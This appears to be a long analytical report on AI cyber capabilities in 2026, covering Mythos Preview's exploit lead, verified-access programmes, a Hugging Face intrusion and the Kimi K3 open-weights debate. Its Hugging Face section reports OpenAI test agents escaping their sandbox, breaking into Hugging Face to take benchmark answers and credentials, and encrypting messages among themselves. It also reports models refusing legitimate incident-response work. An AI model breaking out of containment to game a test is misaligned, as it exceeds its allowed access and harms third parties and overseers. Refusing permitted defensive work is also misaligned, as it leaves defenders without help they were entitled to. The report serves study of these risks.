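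Mythos Preview was less good at judging how serious a flaw was. In April, contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. But in a larger set of 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical, only 1,094 (62.4 percent) turned out to be that serious. The early sample had made the ratings look more accurate than they were, although over a thousand serious flaws is still a lot for a few months' work.

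curl's experience was the best-known argument on the other side. The scan in May reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team found that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was an ordinary bug, and three described behaviour that the documentation already explains. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Those tools had the advantage of going first, as he acknowledges, since they could find the easy bugs.

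Epoch AI infers from the scan that earlier tools had found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found in curl. That is plausible, but curl may still have had serious flaws. In September, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments*, an Anthropic researcher reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, found with the company's new scanner for open-source software. If the flaw was in the code in May, Mythos Preview and the other tools had missed it. In November curl received another 45 supposed vulnerabilities from the scanner. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has said which model runs the scanner, so neither result can be credited to Mythos.

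The case for exclusivity in finding flaws did not hold up. Anthropic had largely conceded the point by May, when it wrote that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Fort's claims also became more specific. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at discovering zero-days, but not at writing exploits or at general reasoning.

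### The lead in building exploits

The evidence on exploits favours Anthropic more clearly. Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure the building of exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend continued, the best models would have reached the same level around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the index alone is not enough to determine how far apart the models were.

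Direct tests of exploit building show a wider gap. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in attacking 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two. These results call for some caution because Anthropic supported the development of both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, another test on which Mythos Preview did especially well, although the scores of competing models are public too.

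AISI, the British government's testing body, built its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also asked models to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete a test on a simulated industrial network.

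AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 soon matched that score, and some sceptics concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing members received the newer version. Comparisons between GPT-5.5 and the early version therefore understated the capabilities that Anthropic was restricting.

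AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it was inside. AISI's tests do not establish that the model could break into a well-run company, because the model started with access to the network, and the simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.6, had a success rate near zero at building exploits by itself. Yet on March 29, three days after FreeBSD published its fix and more than a week before the Mythos announcement, a security project at the firm Calif.io asked Opus 4.6 to build an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* reports that the model produced two working exploits in about four hours. FreeBSD had already disclosed the flaw, so the model did not need to discover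 it, and Carlini and colleagues describe the flaw as fairly simple. Still, the episode means that a model anyone could pay to use was capable of producing Anthropic's best-known exploit.

The exclusivity claim holds only for building exploits. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview could build working exploits far more reliably, and for more kinds of software, than any public model. Neither AISLE nor clearbluejar tried to build one with an open-weight model, so their replications are not evidence against this. Anthropic never expected the lead to last, and in June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

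### The release of Fable 5

On June 2 Anthropic still wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. According to mythos.one, a website that summarises Anthropic's announcements, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lifts these safeguards in some fields. A US government directive soon interrupted access to the new models, but Anthropic's new approach outlasted it. The company now restricted who could use particular capabilities and gave the public the rest of the model, much as OpenAI was doing with its access tiers for security work.

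Passing a request to Opus 4.8 gives the user a model that is much less capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7 percent for Mythos 5, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8 on a test by Irregular in which models must carry out whole attacks. The arrangement works only if Fable 5's filters detect dangerous requests, which is hard in security because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question. A filter that is too strict also sends defenders to the weaker model.

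The restriction had given defenders a 63-day head start, less than the 90 days the software industry usually allows for fixing a flaw before its finder makes it public. Many developers seem to have needed longer. In May, Anthropic said it had reported about 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In October, curl's maintainers, overwhelmed by reports from many sources, decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public, where more people could help but attackers could also read them.

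## Verified access for security work and the Hugging Face investigation

On February 5, 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who defend computer systems fewer refusals than the public gets. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the reason that a defender's request can look the same as an attacker's.

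A classifier, a separate program that screens requests for signs of misuse, may block such a request. If the classifier lets it through, the model may still refuse because of its training. OpenAI can relax the classifier for a single customer by changing the account's settings. To change what the model refuses, OpenAI has to train another version, as it did in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

### OpenAI's tiers

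By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a software flaw that was already public. In the example, a user asks for a working attack on the flaw, which a defender could use to test a repair, and then asks the model to try the attack on a live system.

| Access level in May 2026 | Intended users | Asked for a working attack | Asked to try it on a live system |
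|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Refuses, offers safer help such as a version check | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Writes and documents it | Declines, offers to check systems the user owns |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved teams that carry out authorised test attacks | No example given | Prepares the attack and runs it on a practice server |

The second request named a server but not its owner, so it could have been for an authorised test or a break-in. At the top level, OpenAI was therefore relying on its earlier vetting of the user and on monitoring afterwards.

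OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. So in May, the top access level mainly let customers use abilities that the public model already had. Later versions also differed in ability. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reorganised the restricted levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red on August 10. Red customers got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be better at some kinds of attack as well as more willing to carry them out.

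OpenAI also measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login check. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them with the usual safeguards and 2.0 percent for Blue customers, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. The previous top-level model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 percent, and researchers with access to it had complained of persistent refusals. Blue access removes the classifier, but the model's training still leads it to refuse nearly all requests of this kind. Most of the requests were for attacks, so the figures are weak evidence of how well Blue works for analysing malicious software or investigating a break-in, two of the uses OpenAI recommends it for.

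In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the company rated the model "Critical", the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. The model solved 48.5 percent of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI also added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, which could help with a request like the one about the live server.

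### Who gets approved

In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far more than Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promises clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. The identity check for individuals fits that promise. According to the blogger Willison (2026), they submit a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes, but anyone who wanted the best tools still had to fill in a separate application form.

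OpenAI has more discretion over those applications. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, its help page for applicants, explains that reviewers may ask about an organisation, its security skills and its planned work. They also consider how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. This is hard to measure objectively and could count against a hospital that only wants to protect its own network. However, in September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

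Approval is not automatic, and a commercial contract does not guarantee access to the most permissive model. Approved customers can report a wrongly blocked request to OpenAI support. The help page gives no procedure for appealing a rejection and mentions no outside body that could overrule one.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now sets out three:

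| Tier | What it permits | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

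An established security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one strong credential, such as a testing accreditation. A small firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These are reasonable signs of competence, but independent researchers cannot apply for this tier, however good their record.

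One security researcher's experience suggests that Anthropic can quickly approve people it recognises. Its safeguards blocked the researcher's work one morning, and the company approved the researcher's application about three hours later (AppSec Santa (2026)). The researcher thought the block had been right. The newsletter suggests, based on the early approvals, that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation. Beginners and people who publish under pseudonyms would have little such work to show.

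Applicants outside the United States may face obstacles unrelated to their skill. Anthropic said in October that it considers the laws an organisation operates under and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. OpenAI has given access to NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Ukraine's digital ministry also uses Daybreak. These are all public bodies, and most belong to American allies, so they are poor evidence of how an independent researcher in a country such as Brazil or India would fare. On their pages for applicants, the companies do not say how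 many people they reject or where those people live.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Approval from one AI company does not count with another, unlike a medical licence, which any hospital in the state accepts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. On July 16, 2026, the company announced that an AI agent had broken into its internal systems and accessed some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. It did not know which model had powered the agent.

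OpenAI did not know either. The next day, according to its August technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity by models the company was testing. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

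OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21. It had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on the ExploitGym benchmark, with their refusals reduced to measure their full ability. The models got out of an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke in to get them.

Hugging Face published a much more detailed account on July 27. Its investigators had recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and July 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. On July 28 OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.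 On July 29 it announced that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published their report. It better explains why the agents went so far. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. The account also made OpenAI look less vigilant. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, after another alert, staff traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop.

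### Refusals during the investigation

Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI agents to analyse the attack records because there were too many to read by hand. They first tried closed models through the developers' services, but the analysis required sending the attacker's real commands and code, and the safety systems blocked these requests. Hugging Face did not name the models on July 16, but its July 27 report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work" (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face complained in the report that the models' safeguards treated working out how an exploit functions the same as launching one.

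The team then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to decipher most of the material that the agents had encrypted. The AI analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days. Because the model ran in-house, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 a month earlier, and Fortune (2026), citing Business Insider, described it as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so switching models probably did little to reduce the quality of the analysis.

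The refusals delayed Hugging Face, but the company did not say by how long in its July 16 account, and it attributed no further damage to them. It also had the staff and hardware to find an alternative. Commenting on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a business without expensive servers would be helpless in the same situation. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run the model well enough.

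The problem had already been documented in March, when *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It found that models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained hacking terms. Refusals were most common for some of the most urgent work, including malware analysis and securing systems against attack. The competition's organisers had approved this work, so caution about unauthorised users could not excuse the refusals. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that a team at its writer's workplace had recently had an experience similar to Hugging Face's. By August, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

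Developers can reduce these mistakes by checking users' identities or by judging the content of requests more carefully. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers weigh five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how technically complex the task is. Most of these would probably favour answering Hugging Face's request, since reconstructing a past attack adds little to a new one and investigators do it all the time. But the records contained working attack code, and a criminal could ask for the same analysis to learn how somebody else's exploit works. Judging content more carefully would therefore still leave some wrongful refusals.

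### Defenders and attackers with the same model

The investigation is good evidence that an open-weight model can be valuable to a defender in an emergency. It does not show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because, as SecureWorld's *Alert* points out, attackers can also download GLM-5.2 and use it where Z.AI cannot see what they do. The Chinese company Tencent built a system around GLM-5.2 that reproduced known software flaws in 1,278 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks (Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026)). A security team can use that skill to confirm a flaw before repairing it, but an intruder can also use it as a step towards an attack.

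Comparing the two effects would require counting the attacks that open-weight models made possible and the attacks they helped to stop or contain. Attackers rarely reveal which model they used, so even a large survey would miss many cases, and one well-documented investigation cannot make up for the missing data.

The availability of open-weight models also affects how much good a refusal does. Suppose a filter blocks 100 requests containing attack code, 95 from defenders and five from attackers. If the attackers can switch to an equally good open-weight model, the filter prevents no attacks but still delays the defenders. If the open models are much weaker, the filter may prevent five attacks, which could justify the delay. Defenders can switch too, but they are more likely to be doing it for the first time during an emergency. In November, some security researchers also complained that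 Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with their guardrails removed (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*).

The break-in is not evidence against open weights, because the models responsible were closed. OpenAI had reduced its own models' refusals for a test, so no outsider had to bypass their safeguards. On July 16, Hugging Face had assumed that the attacker was using either a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. As the models' owner, OpenAI could switch off their safeguards, while Hugging Face could not get another developer to relax its safeguards for an investigation.

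Hugging Face has an interest in the argument because its business depends on people sharing open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used OpenAI's announcement of July 21 to call for broad access to AI for every defender. But the company wrote that its experience with the refusals was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaints on to the developers.

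### Whether approval in advance would have helped

OpenAI brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber only after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it could probably have done much of the analysis with GPT-5.5, because the middle tier already covered malware analysis. Approval from Anthropic would have helped less. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, its programme covered Opus and Sonnet at the time, so Fable might have kept refusing. Both companies warn that approved customers may still have requests blocked.

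Applying after the attack began would have been risky. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. The researcher who waited three hours got a much faster answer, but even that is a long time with an intruder in the system. A faster emergency route would help real victims, but attackers would have a strong incentive to pose as victims to gain access.

Even with verified access, Hugging Face would have had to send an outside company a record of its own weaknesses, along with stolen credentials that it might not yet have replaced. Anthropic required customers in its programme to let it retain their data so that it could look for misuse. If Hugging Face had chosen OpenAI's service, the records would have gone to the company whose models had carried out the attack, which neither company knew at the time.

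Many businesses hire specialists after a break-in, as Hugging Face did, and those specialists need approval too. According to OpenAI's help page, customers can use trusted access only for their own internal work. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that a separate partner programme has, since June, let approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the services they sell. Anthropic requires a further application for each service, which takes about a week. A firm that already has these approvals could start work for a new client immediately, even if the client had never applied.

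Approval beforehand would therefore have spared Hugging Face many of the refusals, but the company would still have depended on a developer's rules and had to share its data. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that runs on their own machines before they need it. This is easiest for organisations with spare computers and staff who can run such a model. For a small clinic or a local water company, arranging help from an approved security firm in advance may be more realistic.

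## Kimi K3 and the July 2026 dispute over open weights

On July 16, 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched the model Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. In many tests K3 came close to the best American models, which were all closed. Within a week, US officials were discussing sanctions, and one had accused Moonshot of using answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build K3. American technology companies then argued in public over whether the government should restrict open-weight models.

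### Size, results and price

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so most people will have to use it through a company that hosts it.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), compared the model with closed rivals on dozens of tests. K3 narrowly beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding information on the web. It scored 43.5 percent on a hard exam of academic knowledge, about ten points below Fable 5. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed both models overall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis agreed, ranking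 K3 third on its general index.

K3's results varied widely by subject. The Decoder reports that it ranked first among models at building the visible part of websites, based on human preferences. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it solved about 39 percent of the problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent.

Moonshot charged 40 percent less per token than Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8. But K3 uses an unusually large number of tokens to reach an answer, which makes the price per token misleading. The cost of running all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index is a better guide:

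| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the full index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3 costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol per output token but only 29 percent less to run on the same set of tests, and it is much slower. Taboga calls it "a near-frontier model priced like one". Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was already far cheaper, so price alone does not explain the alarm. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 was near the frontier and would soon be free to download.

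### How many months open models are behind

Researchers measure the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding the first closed model that scored about as well as a given open-weight model and counting the time between the two releases. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general index of ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates based on a separate security index. The British testing body's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its figures on 70 short security tasks and simulated attacks on networks. Its American counterpart, CAISI, combines several kinds of ability in one measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

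| Estimate | Open-weight models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available | General index | About 3 months |
| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Combined measure | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, the stronger of two it tested | Security tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
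| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Security index | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag depended heavily on the test. It was about eight months behind on CAISI's measure but five on AISI's short security tasks. On AISI's simulated company network, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best at the time. It is also unclear from the table whether open models are catching up. AISI found that the lag in security had shrunk from its 2025 level of six to 10 months, while the general lag measured by Epoch AI grew slightly.

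None of these estimates covers K3. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind, and guessed six, adding that it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Epoch AI has found a similar lag among Chinese models, which have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and never by less than four.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking skills and published the results a week after its launch. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models succeeded at this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

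K3 did better on the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to take over. It completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Judged by its first success, K3 was only about three months behind Mythos Preview, but it was far less reliable.

### From the launch to Anthropic's reply

- July 19: David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.
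- July 20: Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that parts of the administration had revived plans to restrict Chinese models. Other officials had stopped several such plans in 2025.
- July 22: Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described both labs as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.
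- July 24: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter in defence of open weights. It had 25 signatories, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing.
- July 25 and 26: OpenAI and Google signed.
- July 27: Moonshot released K3's weights. That night Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply to the letter.

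The list of signatories grew from 25 to about 50 within a day. It had reached 235 by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Microsoft stopped adding names after it passed 270.

OpenAI signed the letter days after Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote in a post that an open-weight world could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape" (quoted in Krywko (2026), *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). The company's official position was milder. A spokesperson said that Chinese progress showed the need for a national framework and was not an argument against openness. Signing was compatible with that position because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions on open models.

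The administration put off the bans it was considering and turned to making American models more competitive, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework for testing models before release explicitly exempts open models already released, though officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese models.

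### The letter's arguments and Amodei's replies

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first argues that open weights increase competition and lower prices, because companies and universities can build on an advanced model without training one. It adds that they can use small, cheap models for simple tasks and pay for a frontier model only when they need one. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases".

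K3 supports the argument less fully than a model under an ordinary open licence would, because anyone who sells access to it and earns more than $20 million a year must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. Graham and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that this covers almost every cloud platform that resells models. Moonshot has released the weights but kept some control over the companies most likely to compete with its own service.

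The letter argues for customer control on the grounds that an organisation with its own copy of a model can keep its data private, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. Amodei accepts this. His own company's customers had experienced the risk of such dependence in June, when US export controls forced Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. An organisation running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept working, although few could afford to run one as large as K3.

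The two sides disagree about whether broad access to capable models would help defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and practise against them. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 fits this argument well. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more. His main example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials. Developing and distributing a vaccine would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

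The letter's signatories were writing about cybersecurity, so Amodei's example from biology does not refute the letter. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to its customers in days, so fast discovery helps defenders in a way it may not in biology. The letter has no equivalent argument for biology, where Amodei is worried about future models.

The signatories also claim that openness makes AI safer, because many researchers can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and they cite open-source software as a precedent. Amodei rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

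The comparison with open-source software has two weaknesses. Nobody can read trillions of weights the way programmers read source code, and Moonshot did not release all its training data. Users of open-source software also install fixes because they want to be safe, while a criminal has no reason to replace a model with a version that refuses more. In a letter his office released on July 29, Senator Tom Cotton, who wanted tougher action, warned that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors and that audits offered only limited assurance. Still, outside researchers can look for backdoors in K3 without Moonshot's permission.

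Both sides accept that nobody can withdraw published weights. The signatories concede that modified copies are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, the last of which come from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Restrictions imposed only after demonstrated harm would come too late to stop copies of a dangerous open-weight model from spreading, but restrictions based on predicted harm could hold back harmless models.

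Amodei opposed a ban, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that preventing American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, and that the most dangerous model might be one that an authoritarian government trained in secret for its army and security services. He preferred to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop large-scale distillation.

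Amodei's testing proposal could still have some of the effects of a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* finds his position ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and he does not explain what should happen then. A closed model with the same abilities might pass the test because its developer can filter requests and ban users. If an open-weight model could pass only by lacking those abilities, a test applied equally to both would stop many more open releases than closed ones.

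People disagree less about testing than the public argument might suggest. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues strongly against restricting open models on speculative grounds, but accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release if necessary. The letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, though they do not ask for it to be required by law.

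### Regulatory capture and commercial interests

Sacks accuses the closed labs of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules protect them from competitors. An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies proposed a way to ban open-source models. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Most of this evidence comes from unnamed sources. It may also be consistent with Amodei's denial, since a lab can seek restrictions without asking for a ban.

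Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer open-weight models. It sells a closed model at premium prices and was preparing to sell shares to the public after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American labs from competition, but denied that this was his aim. The industry proposals he praised would exempt less capable models from testing, including those from start-ups and universities. A rule designed mainly to suppress competition would probably not exempt them, though the strongest rivals, such as K3, would still have to pass the tests.

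The letter's supporters had interests of their own:

- Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so every additional model can bring it business. OpenAI and Anthropic are large customers that want to depend on it less, and users of open models could eventually replace them, as Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out.
- Replit builds its products on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he would welcome.
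- OpenAI sells closed models but may have feared giving the government more power over releases. It had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5 had shown that the government could force a model off the market.

Some companies have interests in both open and closed models. Google and OpenAI signed the letter while selling closed models, and Microsoft, which helped lead the campaign, has invested in OpenAI. Moonshot also had a business reason to release K3's weights. It had run short of computing power and paused new subscriptions soon after the launch, and releasing the weights meant other companies could host K3 for customers Moonshot could not serve.

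Share prices offer weak evidence that other Chinese labs stood to lose more from K3 than American ones did. Between July 15 and 17, Zhipu AI, the listed company behind Z.AI, lost 35.1 percent of its value, and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, lost 17.1 percent. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet sold shares to the public, fell by 5.0 and 1.8 percent. Taboga thinks the pattern fits the arrival of a new competitor to labs that have no other businesses to rely on. He warns against treating the figures as effects of K3, because chip shares were already falling and the US–Iran war had escalated again. If investors were right, though, the American labs needed less protection from K3 than Sacks's charge implies.

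### Distillation

A lab that sells access to its model lets others copy some of the model's abilities even if it never publishes the weights, because a strong model's answers are good training material. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student learns to imitate abilities that somebody else paid to develop. This usually takes much less computing power than the original training. The student's developer does not get the teacher's weights or learn which data and methods produced them.

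Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Kratsios called this legitimate but objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In practice, the complaint is about people who use fraudulent accounts, hide their location or identity, or break a lab's terms of service.

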